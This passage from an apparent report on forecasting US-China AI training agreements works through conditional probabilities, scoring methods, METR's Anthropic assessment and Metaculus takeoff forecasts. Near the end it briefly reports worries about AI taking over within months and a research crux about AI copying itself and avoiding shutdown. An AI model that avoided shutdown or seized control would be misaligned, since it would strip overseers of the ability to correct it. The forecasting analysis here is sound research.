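The answer for a fast takeoff is also 17.5 percent. The word "do" means that someone sets the takeoff speed from outside and changes nothing that came before it.

In practice, many factors could confound a conditional forecast, such as who is president, how large the American lead is and how well the economy is doing. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask people about. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out to the blogger Scott Alexander that an AI forecaster could make a forecast for each one for a modest fee. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander writes that at least one company already tries something similar, but that no one has studied how well it works.

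Forecasters also have to leave anything that takeoff speed causes out of the factors they hold fixed. If a slow takeoff leads to warning shots, and warning shots lead to an agreement, then comparing only futures with the same number of warning shots would hide a real effect of speed. Choosing which factors to hold fixed therefore requires a view about how speed affects politics, which is what people disagree about.

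FutureSearch's solution is to tell its AI to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision, and to forecast what would follow from each option. According to the company, this works when one specific person supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the choice. Nobody decides how fast takeoff will be, so the method doesn't apply directly. It might work better for a president who will decide next month whether to propose a cap on training, although FutureSearch admits that the method didn't fix its own example about the pause.

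### When agreement changes the speed

Cause and effect can also run backwards. Suppose governments have a 10 percent chance of reaching an agreement, whatever the speed. If they reach one, it slows AI down, so takeoff is slow 95 percent of the time. Without one, it is slow half the time. In 1,000 futures that gives:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95 | 5 | 100 |
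| No agreement | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| All | 545 | 455 | 1,000 |

The probability of an agreement is 95/545, or 17 percent, given slow takeoff and 5/455, or 1 percent, given fast takeoff. This roughly 16-fold difference arises only because agreements turned fast takeoffs into slow ones.

The wording of the condition can prevent this. The model questions above count a takeoff as slow only if it would have taken three years or more without government restrictions. Suppose half of the 100 futures with an agreement would have been slow anyway. An agreement then occurs in 50 of the 500 futures at each speed, so the probability of agreement is 10 percent for both.

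A simpler option is to measure the speed before any agreement:

> If AI goes from the Automated Coder to human level in 12 months or less, and the United States and China have not agreed to limit training by then, will they do so within the next two years?

Anyone can check this condition when the time comes, and a later agreement can't change it. Abaluck similarly conditions a sample question about biological disasters on OpenAI releasing a future model without certain extra safeguards. This keeps the response to a danger separate from the danger.

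However, the question ignores agreements signed earlier, which MIRI thinks are the only useful ones. Companies might also slow down in anticipation of a treaty. Relations between the two countries could still be a confounder, so this wording solves only the problem of reverse causation.

### Vivid scenarios seem more likely

People tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982 and reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

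The second event can't be more likely than the first, because every future with an invasion and a suspension includes a suspension. But the average estimate was 0.47 percent for an invasion and a suspension, and 0.14 percent for a suspension. (These are geometric means, which are less affected by very high answers than ordinary averages are.) A similar question about American oil consumption gave a smaller gap. Analysts put a 30 percent fall in consumption at 0.22 percent, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller because people asked about a fall in consumption thought of rising prices without prompting, whereas an invasion of Poland gave them a reason for a diplomatic break that hadn't occurred to them.

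No analyst contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. The same could easily happen in a survey about AI. One group might give a 10 percent chance to limits on training, while another gives 15 percent to a blackout that kills thousands and persuades Trump and Xi to limit training. Forecasters can correctly put P(agreement | blackout) above P(agreement), but a vivid description of the blackout could inflate their estimate of P(agreement | blackout) in the same way.

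Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades testing political experts, found a related problem with scenario exercises. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts considered possible futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and for Japan. The futures covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals rose well above that after the experts imagined different ways each future could come about. Working out how a future could happen made it seem more plausible, and the experts didn't lower the other probabilities to compensate.

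The effect was strongest among people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and were usually the better forecasters. Open-minded people found it easier to imagine each story coming true. The exercises didn't make their forecasts more accurate.

Organisers can partly correct this problem by asking for all the probabilities together and scaling them down to total 100 percent. If someone gives 60, 45 and 25 percent to three futures that cover every possibility, dividing each by the total of 130 percent gives about 46, 35 and 19 percent. This makes the numbers consistent, but it doesn't correct for one story being more vivid than the others. Organisers could also ask half the respondents for their forecasts before showing them any scenario.

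The participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop spent two days with four detailed scenarios, one of which explained how China came to sign a treaty. That story may have raised their forecast for a transparency treaty, which was 16 percent, and the scenario in which a secret project leads to extinction may have lowered it. No second group made forecasts without seeing the scenarios, so the scenarios' effect on the forecast is unknown.

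### Few comparable cases

Forecasters can look at how long past treaties took, as Guest did, but they have no past AI takeoffs to study. Resolving many questions about the first takeoff would help less than resolving as many independent ones, because most of the answers would depend on the same event.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses coins to illustrate the problem. One hidden flip of a fair coin determines whether later flips come up heads two thirds or one third of the time. Before anyone sees a later flip, the best forecast for each one is a 50 percent chance of heads, which gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who always says two thirds scores about 0.22 if the later flips favour heads, and 0.33 if they favour tails.

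The cautious forecaster does better on average, since the mean of 0.22 and 0.33 is about 0.28. But over enough flips, a bolder forecaster will almost certainly win, because one of the two possible bets is always right. Similarly, if takeoff is fast, the people who were sure it would be could top the rankings on hundreds of questions about chips, jobs and treaties. Their record should count as roughly one success, because they were right about one thing.

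### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

The 2023 workshop is one of the few sources of old forecasts about AI policy. Aldred published its results in May 2023, and several of the forecasts' deadlines have passed or nearly passed.

| Forecast made in 2023 | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The US requires developers to report large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, but only until January 2025 |
| Open-source developers match GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes, in 2024 |
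| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes, in 2024 |
| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
| The US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% | No |
| The Chinese president does so | 5% | Apparently not |

President Biden required the reporting in an executive order of 30 October 2023, less than six months after Aldred's summary appeared. The order told the Commerce Department to make companies report any training run above 10^26 operations, using a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The department began requiring reports in January 2024. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

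So a forecast of 15 percent was wrong if the question was whether the United States would introduce such a rule before 2026, but right if it was whether the country would have one in 2026. The six forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.12 if reporting counts as a no, and 0.24 if it counts as a yes, which is barely better than answering 50 percent each time. One ambiguous phrase therefore changes the total score by about as much as the other five forecasts add to it.

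The joint commitment is ambiguous too. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below thresholds they would set themselves. Someone who expected "constrain" to mean an actual slowdown would say this doesn't count. The score is the same either way, because the forecast was 50 percent.

Only one of a pair of conditional forecasts can be scored, because only one of the conditions occurs. The workshop put the chance of US restrictions on computing power by 2025 at 30 percent after a moderate AI catastrophe and 10 percent otherwise. The US imposed no such restrictions, so the forecast that applied scored 0.09 if any incident met the very broad definition of a catastrophe and 0.01 if none did. Both are good scores, but neither shows whether a catastrophe would have made restrictions 20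 percentage points more likely.

Six results are too few to judge the forecasters, but the reporting rule suggests that anyone forecasting an international agreement should probably ask separately whether leaders will make one and whether it will survive the next election. Experts thought the rule unlikely, but the government adopted it within months, without an AI disaster, because the president could do so alone. The rule then disappeared just as quickly. Aldred also reported that participants saw little chance of "meaningful" US action before 2027, meaning action that would noticeably reduce existential risk. A reporting rule that lasted about a year doesn't clearly contradict that.

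### AI systems as conditional forecasters

AI forecasters would make many of these checks easier. They can answer thousands of questions in a day, and different copies can answer the two halves of a pair without seeing each other's answers. They have become very good at ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable over time.

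AI systems seem to find conditional questions harder than ordinary ones. People at the institute told Alexander that in its tests, about a year before his November 2026 article, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump, and thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. They hoped to have better measurements within a few months.

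The institute doesn't seem to have published that test, but an earlier study found a related weakness. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) asked AI models from 2024 for the probability that two events would both happen, that only one would, and that neither would. Conditional probabilities can be calculated from these answers, so errors in the answers usually make the conditional probabilities wrong too.

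On single questions, the best model scored 0.122 and superforecasters scored 0.096, where lower is better. With combined questions included, the best model scored 0.130 and superforecasters scored 0.076. The superforecasters hadn't answered the combined questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate probabilities as if the events were independent. People who could account for the connections between events would probably have done even better. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones in this study, so these scores are weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

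More capable models can also be worse at some forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to predict quantities in the game Freeciv and in real data such as measles cases and house prices. In Freeciv, more capable models did better over short periods but worse over the longest one. They detected rapid growth and projected it forward, so their forecasts were further off when it stopped. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation, but its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

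The computing power used for AI training also grows quickly and could stop suddenly, for instance because of a treaty. An AI forecaster might acknowledge that possibility and then ignore it in the forecast. Merrill and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions often hide this weakness, because a forecast that is ten times too high and one that is a million times too high can lead to the same wrong answer. Asking for a range of dates or durations would expose it.

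So far, though, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Alexander. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5 percent chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved math problems. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, although some of the experts he consulted don't think there's a problem.

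This bias affects P(fast) more directly than P(agreement | fast). A forecaster who expects superintelligence far too late can still have a sound view of how Trump and Xi would react to it. But forecasters who underestimate what AI can do may also underestimate how frightened governments will be.

### Coherence checks

Even when nobody can score a forecast, it can be checked for contradictions. The simplest check, also suggested for the model questions, is whether someone's conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each condition is, add up to their overall forecast. *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* (Hickman, 2025) describes an expert who gives an event a 10 percent chance, but whose answers after considering a related event imply 13 percent.

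Suppose the event is an agreement to limit training, and the related event is a major warning shot. The expert gives the warning shot a 30 percent chance, and puts the agreement at 25 percent with it and 8 percent without it. Then

P(agreement) = 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.131

The expert has to change at least one number, but Hickman doesn't treat the mismatch as an error to remove automatically. If thinking about the warning shot changed the expert's mind, the question was informative.

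Software can also enforce consistency from the start. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that the company's AI forecasts both branches together so that they don't drift apart, as they might in separate runs. This makes the comparison less noisy, but it removes a useful warning sign, because drift between separate runs would show how uncertain the forecasts are. It would be better to forecast the branches both together and separately.

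Coherence checks can show that a set of forecasts is wrong, but passing them doesn't show that the forecasts are right. For example, one forecaster could give agreement a 15 percent chance under fast takeoff and 40 percent under slow takeoff, while another gives 45 and 20 percent, and both could be coherent.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasts on questions that may never resolve. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters, with no communication between them. If the other group is good and the forecaster can't guess its mistakes, the best strategy is to work out the true answer as carefully as possible. On questions that did resolve, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcome. The researchers also used the method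 to estimate how many lives different Covid-19 policies would save, which no country could find out by trying them all.

The method suits takeoff questions because organisers can score forecasts for both branches within days. They could recruit two groups, ask each for P(agreement | fast) and P(agreement | slow), and pay forecasters according to how close their answers came to the other group's medians. They wouldn't have to wait until 2045 or annul the forecasts for the branch that didn't happen.

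Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another group's median penalises people who know something the others don't. Suppose a former Chinese negotiator thinks an agreement has a 20 percent chance under fast takeoff, but expects the other group's median to be 5 percent. If the penalty is the square of the difference, the negotiator would expect a penalty of 0.0225 for an honest answer and none for answering 5 percent, and so has a reason to hide what they know. Organisers could reduce this problem by letting people send evidence to both groups before the final forecasts, or by asking for their own view in a second, unscored answer.

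Groups can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked two AI systems how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One estimated 7 percent and the other 8.8 percent, while a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the systems probably learned from much the same text and used many of the same websites. Two groups that both underestimated AI progress would have got excellent reciprocal scores in every recent year. Pairing groups that are likely to make different mistakes, such as American AI researchers and Chinese diplomats, would help with questions about international agreement.

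## How views on takeoff speed change the overall forecast

Nobody can score forecasts about takeoff and agreement yet, but forecasters can compare their numbers to find out what they disagree about. Suppose three invented forecasters, Anna, Ben and Clara, have each estimated the chance that the United States and China will agree by a fixed date to limit AI training. To keep the arithmetic short, they count every future as either a fast or a slow takeoff.

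| | Chance of fast takeoff | Chance of agreement if fast | Chance of agreement if slow | Overall chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 5% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Ben | 20% | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Clara | 20% | 2% | 12% | 10% |

Anna's overall forecast is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 12.5 percent. Ben's is twice as high, although they agree on how governments would behave at each speed. To settle their disagreement, they should discuss AI research and computer chips rather than diplomacy, because they differ only on how likely each speed is.

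Anna's and Clara's overall forecasts are only 2.5 points apart, but they disagree about how likely a slow takeoff is and how likely it is to lead to an agreement. A survey that asked only for the overall chance would miss this. Anna thinks governments could well reach an agreement if they had time, but that they probably won't have it. Clara thinks they will probably have time but still fail to agree. Good evidence that takeoff will be slow could raise Anna's forecast as high as 30 percent, but Clara's no higher than 12 percent.

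### Splitting a disagreement into parts

The gap between two overall forecasts can be divided exactly into three parts. Let *f* be a person's chance of fast takeoff, *p* their chance of agreement if takeoff is fast, and *q* their chance if it's slow. For persons 1 and 2, the gap is the sum of

- Speed: (*f*₁ − *f*₂) × [(*p*₁ − *q*₁) + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)] / 2
- Agreement if fast: (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*f*₁ + *f*₂) / 2
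- Agreement if slow: (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × [(1 − *f*₁) + (1 − *f*₂)] / 2

Each line takes the difference on one input and weights it by the average of the two people's views on the others. With Anna as person 1 and Clara as person 2:

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Effect on Anna's forecast relative to Clara's |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.50 × (−0.25 − 0.10) / 2 | −8.75 points |
| Agreement if fast | 0.03 × 0.45 | +1.35 points |
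| Agreement if slow | 0.18 × 0.55 | +9.9 points |
| Total | | +2.5 points |

Two large disagreements almost cancel out. Anna's pessimism about speed lowers her forecast by nearly nine points, and her optimism about what governments would do with several years raises it by about ten. Their views on what governments would do in a fast takeoff hardly affect the difference between their forecasts, because both think an agreement would be very unlikely in that case.

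The averages are needed because the effect of changing Clara's view of speed depends on whether she changes her view of politics first. If she adopts Anna's view of speed first, her forecast falls from 10 to 5 percent, a drop of 5 points. If she adopts Anna's view of politics first, her forecast rises to 25 percent, and then adopting Anna's view of speed lowers it by 12.5 points. Neither order is more correct than the other, and the average of the two drops is 8.75 points. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in two countries when part of the difference comes from one population being older.

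Under the formula, the whole 12.5-point gap between Anna and Ben comes from their disagreement about speed. Ben and Clara agree about speed, so their 15-point gap comes entirely from their disagreement about politics, with 14.4 points due to their different views of what happens in a slow takeoff.

The overall forecast can also be written as

P(agreement) = *q* − *f* × (*q* − *p*)

Raising the probability of a fast takeoff by ten percentage points therefore lowers Anna's or Ben's forecast by 2.5 points and Clara's by one. It doesn't change the forecast of someone who thinks speed doesn't matter, and it raises the forecast of someone who thinks a sudden danger would bring governments together. Disagreements about takeoff speed can therefore make little difference to people's forecasts of a treaty.

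### Learning the speed can widen a disagreement

For Anna and Clara, takeoff speed has a negative value of discrimination, like the indicator in the earlier example, because learning it would widen the gap between their forecasts. If takeoff is fast, their forecasts become 5 and 2 percent, a gap of 3 points. If it's slow, they become 30 and 12 percent, a gap of 18 points. The gap today is 2.5 points. Anna should expect it to grow to 7.5 points on average (0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 18), and Clara should expect it to grow to 15.

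Anna and Ben, by contrast, would agree completely once they knew the takeoff speed. A good reason to publish all three inputs is that someone who sees only the totals would guess that Anna disagrees mainly with Ben.

### The September paper on an intelligence explosion

Forecasters in late 2026 disagree a lot about *f*. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preliminary evidence suggests AI that does AI research could compress years of progress "into months or less", but they didn't give a probability. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

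Takeoff speed depends heavily on the returns to research effort, or *r*. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the added workforce doesn't make up for the growing difficulty, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, the two balance and progress continues at the same rate. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up for as long as *r* stays there.

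Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

A simple version of the model shows how sensitive the result is to *r*. If computing power is fixed, each doubling of the AI workforce takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one, which is 11 percent less time when *r* is 1.2 and 28 percent less when it's 1.9. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 20 doublings at the low estimate and about 7 at the high one. If *r* were 0.8, each doubling would take 19 percent longer than the last and there would be no explosion.

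Other obstacles could well slow or prevent an explosion. Researchers need ideas and also computing power for experiments, and the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Chan and colleagues, relying on a July 2026 economic analysis by Tom Cunningham and others, conclude that the productivity gains from AI haven't reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

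Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, emphasises the time it takes to get from one generation of AI to the next. If this can't fall below three months, for example, a six-month takeoff has room for only two generations. Ord shows that runaway growth, where the curve becomes vertical at some date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Fast takeoff doesn't require runaway growth, though. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical, and this could still take AI far beyond human level within a year.

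Chan and colleagues also make claims relevant to the other two inputs. They warn that an explosion would leave less time to coordinate a slowdown, which is a reason for a low *p*, and that the prospect of one could lead rivals to threaten pre-emptive action. But they want governments to prepare in advance by negotiating agreements and developing ways to verify them. If governments did so, *p* would rise.

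### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most discussed new evidence came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

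The estimate is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that it changed its mind about this several times and isn't confident in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check much of the work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic said it did to avoid helping other developers go faster.

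In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Writing code 12 times faster also may not speed up research by as much, because programmers may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

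How much this should change anyone's *f* depends on what they expected beforehand. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone with that view has good reason to revise it. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, changed his own view only slightly because he had already taken the companies' statements seriously. METR measured acceleration before AI reaches human level, which is some evidence that the feedback loop is strong but doesn't directly show how long the step from human level to superintelligence will take.

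### The AI Futures Project's revision

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. They changed their minds after METR's report. In their November update, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, they all expect a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over AI research, in 2027. Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

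These forecasts are mainly about timelines, but they also imply something about takeoff speed. If automated research comes in 2027 and AI that matches the top experts comes before the end of that year, the step between them takes less than 12 months. The project's forecasters think there is a substantial chance of this. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) reports that the project's December 2025 model had much later central dates, with the Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence more than three years later, in July 2034.

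Even so, the step from automated research to top-expert AI mostly comes before takeoff as defined here, which begins at roughly human level. A forecaster could accept every number in the November update and still think the last step, to superintelligence, will take several years, for instance because it requires far more chips than anyone has. A slow last step seems less likely if AI has just moved quickly through the previous stage.

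The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so they are suitable estimates of *f*, which should describe the speed without an agreement. The same forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, the dates in their update would be wrong, but this wouldn't make the update a mistake, since it assumed no such slowdown.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent. Paul Christiano also sounds more worried than he used to. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him in September as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who now saw "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. By November, according to Mowshowitz, he thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. These worries are consistent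 with slow takeoff under Christiano's economic test, described earlier. World output could still double over four years before it doubles in one, with AI taking over near the beginning of that period.

### Metaculus on the length of the transition

For years, Metaculus has asked how many months will pass between "weak AGI", a form of human-level AI with relatively modest requirements, and the first superintelligence. It also has a question about the first "superintelligent oracle". The last column gives the range between the lower and upper quartiles.

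| Endpoint | Date of forecast | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12–142 months |
| Superintelligent AI | July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8–120 months |
| Superintelligent AI | October 2025 | 32.8 months | 9–135 months |
| Superintelligent oracle | February 2025 | 19.1 months | 5–98 months |
| Superintelligent oracle | October 2025 | 22.4 months | 5–159 months |

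The medians are around two or three years, but the forecasts are very uncertain. In October 2025, the community put a quarter of its probability on transitions of less than about nine months and another quarter on transitions of more than 11 years. In July 2025, it gave a 12 percent chance to a transition of over 50 years. All these forecasts are older than METR's report, and people may well give shorter estimates now.

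Drawing a smooth curve through these figures gives an estimate of *f*. For superintelligent AI in October 2025, the curve gives about a 29 percent chance of a transition in under one year, 23 percent for one to three years, and 48 percent for more than three years. The same method gives 39, 17 and 44 percent for the oracle. These conversions are rough. Weak AGI is also an earlier starting point than the human-level AI in the model questions, so the chance of a fast takeoff as those questions define it should be somewhat higher.

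Suppose someone shares Anna's and Ben's views on politics and, for illustration, puts the chance of agreement at 15 percent for in-between speeds. Their overall forecast is 19 percent with the figures for superintelligent AI (0.29 × 5 + 0.23 × 15 + 0.48 × 30) and 18 percent with the figures for the oracle. The choice of endpoint changes the chance of a fast takeoff by ten points, but it changes the forecast of an agreement by only about one and a half points.

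### When the inputs move together

The formula treats the three inputs as separate, but a single piece of news can change more than one of them. Suppose someone started the autumn thinking there was a 30 percent chance of fast takeoff and shared Anna and Ben's views on politics, which gave them an overall forecast of 22.5 percent. After reading METR's report, they raise the chance of fast takeoff to 50 percent. If they change nothing else, their forecast falls to 17.5 percent.

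But governments can read the report too. If AI progress visibly speeds up before takeoff begins, leaders may become alarmed earlier, and a fast takeoff will be less of a surprise. If this forecaster therefore raises the chance of agreement under a fast takeoff from 5 to 12 percent, their overall forecast becomes 21 percent, which reverses most of the fall. Raising that chance to 15 percent would reverse all of it.

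It's hard to say how large this second effect should be. Public evidence of a fast takeoff could also persuade a government that it has a chance to win the race, which should lower *p*. Someone who updates only *f* after a report like METR's implicitly assumes that governments will learn nothing from it, or that the two reactions cancel out. That might be right, but the forecaster should have a reason for assuming it.

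### How much the wording matters

What counts as an agreement can make more difference than takeoff speed. These Metaculus forecasts are all for 2030.

| What has to happen | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China sign a treaty that limits AGI | June 2026 | 5% |
| The US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | October 2024 | 20% |
| The same | July 2025 | 19% |
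| The same | Later in 2025 | 16% |
| The US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | January 2025 | 35% |
| The same | Later in 2025 | 26% |
| An international agency is set up to oversee transformative AI | February 2025 | 50% |

The 5 percent and the 50 percent are 45 points apart, while Anna's forecast would change by only 25 points if she went from being certain of a slow takeoff to being certain of a fast one.

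The differences mostly make sense. A treaty that limits AGI belongs on the two most demanding levels of agreement, whereas one that "controls or monitors" AI could require only transparency. The agency question is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but countries might set up an agency without giving it comparable powers, and the United States and China might not both join. Forecasters were far from sure about the agency question, with Metaculus showing a range of 20 to 65 percent around the 50 percent figure.

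Wording doesn't explain the whole 45-point difference. The two forecasts were made more than a year apart, and 110 people answered the treaty question, compared with 69 for the agency question. The cleanest comparison is between the 16 and 26 percent figures, which Metaculus displayed on the same page. On those figures, the gap between being party to a treaty and only signing it is ten points, but 22 people answered one question and 26 the other, so a few unusual forecasters could account for some of it.

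The forecast also depends on the deadline. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a treaty that controls or monitors AI at 19 percent by 2030, 30 percent by 2035 and 40 percent by 2040.

A short deadline can also make takeoff speed matter little. In June 2026 the median Metaculus forecast put weak AGI at the end of May 2028. If a transition of about 33 months followed, superintelligence would arrive in early 2031, and a treaty signed before 2030 would have to come in the first 19 months. Most of the extra time a slower takeoff might give diplomats would come after the deadline. For someone who expects this timeline, the 5 percent forecast is mainly about politics in the next three years. The forecast depends much more on takeoff speed for someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November dates, because the whole of a fast takeoff could then fit before 2030.

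### An attempt to find what people disagree about

Anna, Ben and Clara disagree neatly because they are invented. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how well real people can find the source of a disagreement about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It published *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* in March 2024.

The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI. The other 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and debating online and on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. They were looking for cruxes, which in this study meant the questions whose answers would change people's minds the most. These questions would usually resolve by 2030.

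At the start, the worried group's median forecast of catastrophe was 25 percent and the sceptics' was 0.10 percent. At the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Many participants said the arguments they heard weren't why they changed their forecasts.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, who were 22.7 points apart, learning the answer in 2030 should narrow the gap by about 1.2 points, or 5 percent. AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were a poor crux.

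The institute thought misunderstanding was an unlikely explanation for why the groups stayed so far apart, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. Their expectations for the years up to 2030 also explained little. The groups differed much more about the long run, and one of those differences closely resembles a disagreement about takeoff speed. The sceptics saw a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group saw an 88 percent chance. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

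They also disagreed about how well society would respond to the dangers, a question closer to *p* and *q*. Both disagreements seemed to come from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. If people's forecasts of an agreement form in a similar way, a person's *f*, *p* and *q* may all come from one general outlook, and changing one number by argument will be difficult.

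The 5 percent is the share of a disagreement about treaties that one question about AI's abilities would explain by 2030. That question wasn't about takeoff speed, so the figure doesn't show how much takeoff speed could explain. The institute points out that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, people would already disagree less. The contributions of several cruxes can't simply be added up, because the answers are probably related. For example, an AI that can avoid being shut down is more likely to exist in a world where AI can also copy itself.

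The participants also forecast a very different outcome, extinction by 2100, which nobody will be able to check for a long time, whereas a forecast of a treaty by 2030 can be checked by then. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and recruited the worried group through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Twenty-two people chosen this way can't represent diplomats or AI researchers in general. They made their forecasts in 2023, before AI wrote most of the code at the companies that build it.

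A similar study of international agreement would be cheap to run. Each pair could give all three inputs before and after several weeks of discussion, and the formula would show whether they had moved closer on technology or on politics. It would also identify pairs like Anna and Clara, who might otherwise take eight weeks to discover that they had disagreed from the start.
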